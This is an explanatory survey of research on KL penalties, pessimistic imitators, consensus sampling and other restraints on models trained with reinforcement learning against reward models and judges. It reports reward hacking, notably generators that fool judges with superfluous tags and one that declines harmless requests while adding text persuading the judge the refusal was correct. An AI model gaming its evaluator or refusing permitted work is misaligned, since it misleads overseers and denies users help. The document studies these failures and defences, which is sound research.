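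In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader raised a different doubt, arguing that if past rewards reliably predict reward in a new situation, past behaviour probably predicts normal behaviour there too. Another replied that people can judge results in more cases than they can judge methods, since someone might reward a cure for malaria without recognising the steps that led to it. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether outputs look normal at several scales. A summary of the silent conversation might look strange even if each token looks likely. This would need testing, because a summary can also leave out what is strange.

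### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) that replaces the weighted average of hypotheses with a minimum. A discriminator could compare the agent with human data directly, but there is no data on how people behave in a situation that has never arisen.

The design ranks the hypotheses by their current weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ and keeps hypothesis $n$ if

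$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain, and they give three possible actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator gives the actions 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a human to choose.

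If the true human policy is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the humans, so an agent that stays within a KL budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the humans. In the coin example, the hypothesis "always tails" would remain, the imitator would give heads a probability of zero, and any agent with a finite budget would have to avoid heads. If the true policy started with weight $w$, it remains among the hypotheses forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$.

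This protection requires frequent interruptions when the hypotheses disagree. If they agree on only 90 per cent of the probability at each token, the imitator stops for help about once every ten tokens and completes a 100-token reply unaided about once in 38,000 attempts. An agent trained against this imitator would also need to be able to stop for help, because there may be no complete policy within its budget.

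The need for help fades with experience. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime. They also simulated a travel agent's assistant that learned the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients, starting from about half a million hypotheses and with $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. The theorem is far less reassuring than the simulation, because with these settings and equal starting weights its upper bound on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

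Several other obstacles stand between this imitator and a usable anchor:

- The guarantee requires the true human policy to be among the hypotheses, which is unlikely to be exactly true of any practical model.
- Developers have to set $\alpha$ well below that policy's starting weight, which they don't know.
- Nobody has a tractable way to build the imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

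Even a perfect version of this approach would limit what the agent can achieve. One LessWrong reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, and expect the approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best a superhuman system could manage.

### Later proposals

Some reliance on help may be unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that when mistakes can be irreparable, an algorithm must in general either query its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the rate of queries can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that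 can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that developers can already run. It uses $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, but doesn't require knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under all $k$. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections it gives no answer. For any kind of harmful output, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

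In one test, two of three image sources were ordinary and the third produced images with a hidden credit card number. With $R$ at 4, the method returned an image for all 30 prompts, and none contained a hidden number. The test was deliberately easy, because the third source gave its own images a probability of one. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree very little on long outputs. The method also can't remove a fault that all the models share, so if they all give some probability to a silent teacher, their consensus will too.

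Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the argument about unprecedented events to design a safer agent. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as $-L$. When something simple and new happens, the model still assigns some probability to a reward of $-L$ forever after. This kind of hypothesis let the reward-maximiser escape the KL constraint, but here it lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward. If the estimate falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes control.

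They prove that the optimising part of the agent never triggers an event $E$ before a mentor does, provided that $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$ for some constant $C$. The agent also performs about as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. But each extra bit of complexity that designers want to cover doubles the necessary $L$, and also doubles the theorem's upper limit on how often the mentor has to step in for safety. The agent is uncomputable, and it treats harmless novelty the same as dangerous novelty. It might build a successor without the safeguard, and the mentor might be unable to stop it.

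Another approach is to keep the predictor but not optimise against it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training a system only to estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no reward for the effects of its answers. It could then act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) provides some of the mathematics for such a guardrail, using a set of plausible theories much like the pessimistic imitator's to bound the probability of harm. But the agent may still be an optimiser, and if developers train it to get past the guardrail, it could learn to seek out actions whose danger the predictor underestimates.

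## Language models trained against judges and answer checkers, with and without a KL penalty

Several developers of language models stopped using a KL penalty while theorists were looking for something stronger. They dropped it mainly when training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A generator has more flaws to exploit when its reward comes from a learned reward model or from another language model acting as a judge, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on how much a KL penalty helps in those cases.

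### Three kinds of proxy reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three proxies. The learned reward model of the earlier experiments gives each answer a score $R$ and assumes that people prefer answer $a_1$ to answer $a_0$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(a_1) - R(a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

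and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

An answer checker is a program that compares a model's final answer with a known correct one. It has to find the final answer within the model's working, so developers usually also reward the model for putting the answer in a set format.

A judging model is a language model that scores an answer using the question, written criteria and often the correct solution. It can recognise a valid proof or an unusual but equivalent way of writing a number, either of which a simple program might reject.

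Persuasive wording can get a wrong answer a high score from a reward model or a judge, but not from a program that compares two numbers. However, the program also gives full marks to a correct answer reached through nonsensical reasoning.

### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a model to reason at length, drops the KL penalty. The penalty suits training on human preferences, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way from its starting point, and the team concluded that the restriction was unnecessary. They also considered reward models prone to hacking, so they used a check that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They rewrote the problems to make every answer an integer, which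 the checker was less likely to misread.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from almost zero to 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an ordinary GRPO run. The report lists how much each of five changes added. It also argues for removing the KL penalty, but does not measure the effect because removal is not one of the five changes.

DAPO still limited each update. Under the usual clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 had no effective limit. Common tokens therefore gained more easily than rare ones, and the sampled answers to some questions became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent kept the outputs more varied. Over a long run, clipping restrains a generator much less than a KL penalty does, because it limits change only relative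 to the generator's own recent version. A token that gains 28 per cent in each of ten rounds becomes almost twelve times as probable.

The answer check did not improve the quality of the text, and the team found gibberish and repeated words in very long answers. They gave long answers more weight in the loss so that training could penalise these patterns properly, and they also penalised excessive length. Like the rules against carbon chains in Sequence Tutor, these measures address faults that people had already noticed.

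Systems published since then differ in whether they use the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the open language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it, while Kimi K2 kept it to keep training stable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because its developers' two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the generator and a reference model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that assists with peer review, uses a penalty with a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

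Some KL penalties are used to stabilise training rather than to keep the generator close to a fixed model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained networks from scratch, so there was no base model to stay close to. Its penalty measured divergence from the version of the generator that had produced the current batch of outputs. Without it, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward arrived only at the end of a sequence. Like clipping, this kind of penalty stops the generator from moving too far based on old samples, but it lets the generator drift any distance over many batches.

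A frozen reference model is harder to do without when the reward model is learned. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training worked well, every model trained with the bonus soon over-optimised. At lower learning rates, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still ended up no better than the supervised model it started from. Each setting was run only once, so this odd result may be due to chance. Overall, the results agree with Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, in which an entropy bonus also failed.

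### A KL penalty against a judge's errors

A judging model can work well as a reward. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to explain and mark each step of a mathematical solution, then used its final verdict to train a model with 7 billion parameters, with a KL weight of only 0.001. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for a model trained on an answer check. However, generators exploited the verifier, and the researchers had to add countermeasures.

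Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, and judges are much easier to exploit on these requests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-standard experiment. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores, then used those models as judges to train three generators for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

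Every judge that gave a score without reasoning first led to severe over-optimisation. Most generators eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as they did with larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The team then tested whether a KL penalty could prevent this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar over-optimisation at every weight. The paper also reports that generators with weights above 0.01 reached high scores from the training judge. This may be an error, since a heavier penalty makes high scores harder to reach, and the smaller weights should therefore be the ones that reach them.

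Liu and colleagues consider the result consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. A large enough weight must keep the generator near its starting point, so the sweep shows only that weights up to 0.1 were too small or did not help at the distances they allowed.

The effective weight of the KL penalty may also have fallen during training. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, but it does not rescale the KL penalty. The penalty therefore becomes weaker relative to the score when scores in a group vary less, as when nearly every answer gets the same high score. With a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, a one-point improvement offsets about 10 nats of divergence. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points, the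 same improvement offsets about 50 nats.

### When the gold judge was fooled too

Liu and colleagues also trained judges to reason before scoring, by having them imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Generators trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also received high scores from the gold judge.

The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these generators and found that it had learned to deceive judges. In every output, it declined a harmless request and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was correct. The gold judge already had instructions to give manipulative answers a low score, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

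The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The trained Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Another version, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 per cent on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8.

Experiments with a gold model can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, and here such an error made over-optimisation look like progress. One possible warning sign was that the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the generators had found a new strategy rather than improved steadily.

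Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict over-optimisation. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8, slightly above the 85.9 of the smaller reasoning judge. Giving it a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement to 89.7, but the generator trained against it still over-optimised. These scores were measured only on answers from existing models, not on those a generator learns to write during training.

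It is unclear whether a KL penalty would have stopped the deception, because the generators trained against reasoning judges had no penalty and the sweep used only a judge without reasoning. The researchers recommend using several judges and training them on deceptive outputs, which would make them more like discriminators.

### Sharp peaks in the proxy reward

Ackermann and colleagues propose a restraint on the generator that does not depend on its distance from the base model. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer causes a large change in its score. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score only when it has a particular format.

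The argument is that penalising steep gradients tends to lead training to flat optima, where small changes to the generator's parameters hardly lower the reward. At a flat optimum, the generator rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, the proxy must be wrong about at least one answer in any such pair.

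The last step can be made exact. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most $m$, and call a pair "sharp" if the proxy scores differ by more than a larger number $K$. If a fraction $P$ of the pairs that the generator produces are sharp, the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2 P$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $K = 3$, the bound is about $0.22P$. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

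To find flatter optima, the researchers use gradient regularisation, which adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|g\|^2$ to the loss. Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the current parameters $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Differentiating this term directly would be expensive, so they estimate it by moving the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon g$ and computing the gradient again. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

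$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\left[g + \gamma\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi + \varepsilon g) - g}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

The difference between the two gradients is large where the slope changes quickly, and the correction pushes the generator towards gentler slopes. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the two $g$ terms cancel and the generator follows the gradient measured at slightly worse parameters. The paper's formula has $\gamma/2$ where its code has $\gamma$, which only rescales the setting. Each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

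### Resetting the reference model

The team first tested the idea indirectly, with a method that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator after a set number of steps. Researchers had originally introduced these resets to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum suggests that resets should make over-optimisation worse. If $p$ is the base model and training reaches the optimum in each round, the first two rounds give

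$$\pi_1(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2(x) \propto \pi_1(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} = p(x)\,e^{2r(x)/\beta}$$

After $i$ rounds, the result is the same as after one round with the coefficient $\beta/i$. In the three-output example from the discussion of Sequence Tutor, a coefficient of 2 gives the exploit 6.7 per cent of the probability after one round and 83 per cent after two.

In the experiment, however, resets helped. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a gold reward model compare the summaries with reference summaries. Compared with a fixed KL penalty whose coefficient had been tuned, resets raised the win rate of Pythia models from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent at 1 billion parameters and from 68.5 to 76.4 per cent at 2.8 billion. For Qwen2.5, resets raised the win rate from 54.1 to 70.2 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters but hardly changed it at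 1.5 billion (82.5 to 82.0 per cent).

With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no smaller fixed coefficient matched the resets. Lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, while keeping the original reference, did better than a fixed penalty but still fell short. The two schemes have the same theoretical optimum, so the advantage of resets must come from the path training takes or from how close it gets to the optimum. The gradient jumped after each reset. As it shrank again, the optimum became flatter and the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences better. This supports the theory about sharp peaks, but the gradient became much smaller only after the reward had stopped rising. Each round has to continue past that point, so the method needs many more steps than ordinary training.

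### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

The team then tested explicit gradient regularisation, without a KL penalty, on Qwen2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, the reward came from a learned reward model and the score was the win rate against reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the correct answer, and the score was the percentage of problems answered correctly.

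| Task and reward | Parameters | Before RL | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, answer check | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
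| | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With an answer checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and did not help the larger one, which supports the developers who dropped it. But dropping it everywhere would be dangerous. When trained against a judge without any restraint, the larger model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage.

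That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found no benefit from a KL penalty at any weight, but the algorithms differed. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the penalty kept its full weight as the scores became more alike. The type of exploit may also matter. Superfluous tags are presumably improbable under the base model, so they incur a large KL penalty, whereas a judge can also overrate fluent answers that incur only a small one.

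Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row, but the comparison favours it somewhat. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers did not tune the KL weight of 0.05, and they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for unrestrained training but apparently not for the KL penalty. They tuned the KL weight on the instruction task, where the margins at the two smaller sizes were under 2 percentage points. On that task, GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the preferences and judged the answers, so its errors would not show up in the win rates.

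Even with an answer check, a generator could get most of the reward while being wrong, because a correct answer to a GSM8K problem earned up to 2 points and perfect formatting up to 3. Without regularisation, the smaller model focused too much on format. Gradient regularisation slightly lowered the formatting reward but improved accuracy. Designers can also make sure that format alone earns nothing. *Aryabhata 2* does this by multiplying the scores for accuracy and format, and Rahman and colleagues do it by giving no reward to a badly formatted solution.

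On MATH, a harder set of problems, unrestrained training improved accuracy in every group of questions for 250 steps. By step 1,000, accuracy had risen from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest group but fallen from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent, and final overall accuracy was 57.6 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for unrestrained training. The researchers call the neglect of hard questions a form of reward hacking. It may simply be a failure of training, because more correct answers on hard questions would also have raised the proxy reward.

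The theory has larger gaps than the experiments. It assumes that the generator chooses continuous actions with Gaussian noise, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also needs a distance measure between answers under which the true reward changes gradually. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the distance would have to reflect meaning rather than spelling.

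A proxy reward can also be flat but inaccurate. If a proxy overrates a whole region of similar answers, gradient regularisation could steer the generator towards that region, where a small gradient would be a misleading sign of accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it. The deceptive refusals that Liu and colleagues found might be an example, since the refusals succeeded with two different judges and on many kinds of request. Nobody has tested gradient regularisation on them.

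### Does distance from the base model matter in itself?

The argument for dropping the KL penalty is that moving away from the base model is a normal result of learning. Wang and colleagues use no explicit KL penalty and adjust the reward for possible errors. They argue that keeping a model near a reference also suppresses valuable improvement. They still measure the divergence during training, but use it to decide how large an error to guard against.

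Staying close to the base model can matter even when the reward is correct, because it can reduce forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well on new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount forgotten depended on the KL divergence between the trained and base models, measured on the new task. One test used images of digits and accepted any even label for an even digit. A model could therefore solve the task perfectly in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. Both training methods followed the same curve relating divergence to forgetting.

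Lambert reports that divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in that work. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27 per cent of the variation, across several language models, training methods and datasets. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The stronger result came mostly from synthetic tasks, so the weaker one is probably a better guide to ordinary training.

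Neither result shows that the usual KL penalty prevents forgetting. According to *Retaining by Doing*, the divergence in question averages over the base model's outputs, so it is large when the trained model stops producing them. The usual penalty increases little in that case. Reinforcement learning also tends to find solutions near the base model without a penalty, because it learns from outputs that the model already produces. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that developers rarely train until the generator stops changing, which also limits its distance from the base model. A more direct remedy for forgetting is to keep training on the original data, as InstructGPT's developers did by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning.

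#### Whether the penalty preserves variety

A KL penalty might still help preserve diversity, even if it does not reliably stop exploits or forgetting. In the planning experiments of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, diversity fell continuously without a penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a small task with 100 possible actions, including two separate groups of rewarded actions. GRPO kept both groups with any KL weight above zero. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct answer, collapsed onto one group at every KL weight. The correct answers given to the copy came mostly from the group that was already more common, so the training signal favoured that group.

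GRPO did less well on a harder task, in which a language model had to find paths through a graph. Several paths were valid, but some were longer and harder to follow. Although every run had a KL penalty, GRPO's outputs covered relatively few kinds of path until the researchers also rewarded each attempt for differing from the others.

The formula for the optimum explains part of this difference, because it preserves the relative probabilities of outputs only when their rewards are equal. Suppose a base model tries an easy route and a hard route equally often, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. If training keeps only the successful attempts, in their original proportions, the easy route's share rises from 50 to 64 per cent. A larger loss of variety must come from training that fails to reach the optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes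 this to the asymmetry of the KL divergence, and adds that minimising the divergence in the opposite direction would require samples from the ideal generator, which are not available.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides the reward by the probability the generator currently gives the outcome, which is similar to ORGAN's penalty on duplicates. Training then settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, and a KL penalty is needed only to keep the generator near the base model. This preserves variety but doesn't protect against a faulty reward. In the three-output example, where the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10, the exploit would get 77 per cent of the probability.

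## Image and video generators anchored to real pictures

A program can count the giraffes in a picture or read the words on a sign, but it can't check whether the picture looks good. Developers who train image and video generators by reinforcement learning therefore rely on narrow rules or learned preference models, and generators exploit both. Besides KL penalties and discriminators, researchers have tried anchoring the generator by continuing to train it on real pictures alongside the reward.

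### Denoising steps as actions

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real pictures and having a network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. Flow models are similar, but learn which direction leads from noise to a picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the slightly cleaner picture. The model receives its reward when the picture is finished.

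A flow model normally involves no chance after the initial noise, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise at every step and correcting the direction so that the distribution of pictures at each stage stays the same. Each step then draws from a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ that comes from the network and a fixed standard deviation $s$. Its KL divergence from the same step of the frozen model is

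$$\frac{\|\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

If the mean of a denoising step moves by one standard deviation, that step adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence, and ten such steps add 5 nats. The total includes every step from noise to picture, so the penalty can also discourage changes to intermediate steps that leave the finished picture the same.

### What over-optimised pictures look like

Over-optimisation causes different faults depending on the reward. PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, tends to favour oversaturated colours. A reward for legible text produces simplified pictures with one large caption in the middle. Video generators may produce garish, almost motionless clips that ignore the prompt. Generators can also lose variety, producing nearly the same picture from different starting noise.

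Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, trace part of the problem to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Four pictures that score 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 produce the same training signal as four that score 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the second set may differ only by noise in the reward model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, left out the division when they trained a generator to write legible text. This raised the average score on HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, from 8.11 to 8.32. The base model had scored 9.70, so this change alone recovered little of the loss.

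### What a KL penalty preserves

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. The second measures how accurately the picture reproduces a given text, and the third is PickScore. They generated pictures for a separate set of prompts and scored them with DeQA, which detects distortion and lost detail, and ImageReward, which predicts human preference. The base model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

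| Reward (base model's score) | KL penalty | Score on the reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (0.63) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Legible text (0.59) | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (21.72) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty preserved image quality for the two narrow rewards, with almost no loss of reward. For PickScore, quality held up with or without the penalty, perhaps because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. However, the pictures converged on a single style without the penalty.

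Liu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. This may be compatible with what Gao and colleagues found for language models, although the two results seem to conflict. In Gao's experiments, a penalised generator also reached a given proxy score with less divergence, but its gold score depended only on the divergence. An object detector is mostly accurate about objects but does not measure anything else in the image, so a generator that learns to count while changing less is likely to keep more of its original image quality.

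The main drawback was that penalised runs took longer to reach the same reward. He et al. compared runs of equal length and found a larger drop in score. After 2,000 steps on GenEval, a generator with a KL penalty scored 0.81, against 0.94 without one. Liu et al. also report that their penalised generators still exploited the reward on some prompts. All of these figures come from automatic scorers.

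Some developers still omit the penalty. *DiffusionART* (2026) describes training a 13-billion-parameter video generator without it, and reports reaching a given visual quality score with 22 times less computing time than a rival method. But the same model, VideoReward, provided both the reward and the evaluation scores, so we can't tell from those scores whether the generator exploited it.

### When the frozen model is unreliable

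*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual KL penalty has a basic weakness for diffusion models. The penalty compares the model being trained with a frozen model on half-finished pictures from the model being trained. As training makes these pictures less like the ones the frozen model learned from, its predictions become a poor guide. Small shifts at each step can also add up to a large one.

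To test this, they trained a video generator with a KL coefficient of 0.1, ten times their usual setting. The divergence levelled off midway through training, but the videos later developed unrealistic noise textures. Cohen and colleagues had similarly argued from theory that staying close to an imitation of trusted behaviour does not guarantee staying close to the behaviour itself.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), measures the divergence in the other direction and from the data:

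$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log \pi(x)$$

Researchers call this the forward KL divergence, and they call the usual penalty the reverse KL divergence. Only the second sum depends on the generator. It is the average log-probability that the generator assigns to real examples, which maximum-likelihood training raises.

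The probability of a finished picture is hard to compute for a diffusion model, but the divergence over the whole path from picture to noise is simple. Each step compares two normal distributions with the same spread, which leaves a squared distance between their means. That distance can be rewritten as the squared error in predicting the noise, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$, where $x_t$ is a real picture $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ added, $t$ is the step and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Apart from a weight for each step and a constant, this is the model's original training loss. Developers can therefore apply the anchor by continuing ordinary training on real pictures alongside the reward, without keeping a frozen model in memory.

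### Forward and reverse divergence on two kinds of picture

Suppose half of the data are photographs and half are drawings, except for one distorted picture in a million. One generator almost stops making drawings, and another makes a distorted picture one time in ten.

| Photographs | Drawings | Distorted | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | one in a million | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
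| 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |

If the first generator made only one drawing per million images, its reverse divergence would hardly change, at 0.69 nats, but its forward divergence would rise to 6.2 nats. Forward divergence is therefore much better at protecting variety. It is worse at excluding exploits, because devoting a tenth of the output to something unnatural adds only 0.11 nats (−ln 0.9), however unnatural that output is.

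In the three-output example from the discussion of Sequence Tutor, the reverse penalty with a coefficient of 2 limits the exploit to 6.7 per cent of the probability. Switching to the forward penalty and changing nothing else raises the exploit's share to 77 per cent.

DDRL's theorem avoids this by changing the reward as well. It replaces the reward $r$ with

$$-e^{-(r-Z)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a kind of average reward under the data. This quantity never exceeds zero, so it limits high scores much as Fu and colleagues' bounded reward does. In the three-output example, the exploit's lead over the better output shrinks from 4 to 0.8, measured in units of $\beta$. Ye and colleagues prove that the optimum is then proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. This is the familiar KL-penalised optimum with the data in place of the reference model, and it returns the exploit's share to 6.7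 per cent. A proxy that badly overrates an output can therefore still dominate at a small $\beta$.

The experiments omit this change and use GRPO's normalised scores, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. Normalisation sets its own limit, because no video in a group of eight can score more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average. Using the same network to denoise both real and generated pictures may matter more in practice than the formula, because the network probably can't learn to add strange textures to its own output without also getting worse on real pictures.

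Forward KL also requires a flexible generator. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains a simple controller with a single normal distribution over its actions. It uses reverse KL because forward KL would spread that distribution across separate good actions and the bad ones between them. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) uses a diffusion model to control robots and finds that forward KL works better.

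### Votes on a million GPU hours of training

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video generator with 2 and 14 billion parameters, using about a million GPU hours. They compared it with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty but starts every attempt at a prompt from the same noise. In a first round of 256 training iterations, the other two methods produced videos that people liked less than the base model's. The team then halved the number of iterations, used the best settings they could find for those two methods, and asked fifteen researchers to compare pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them.

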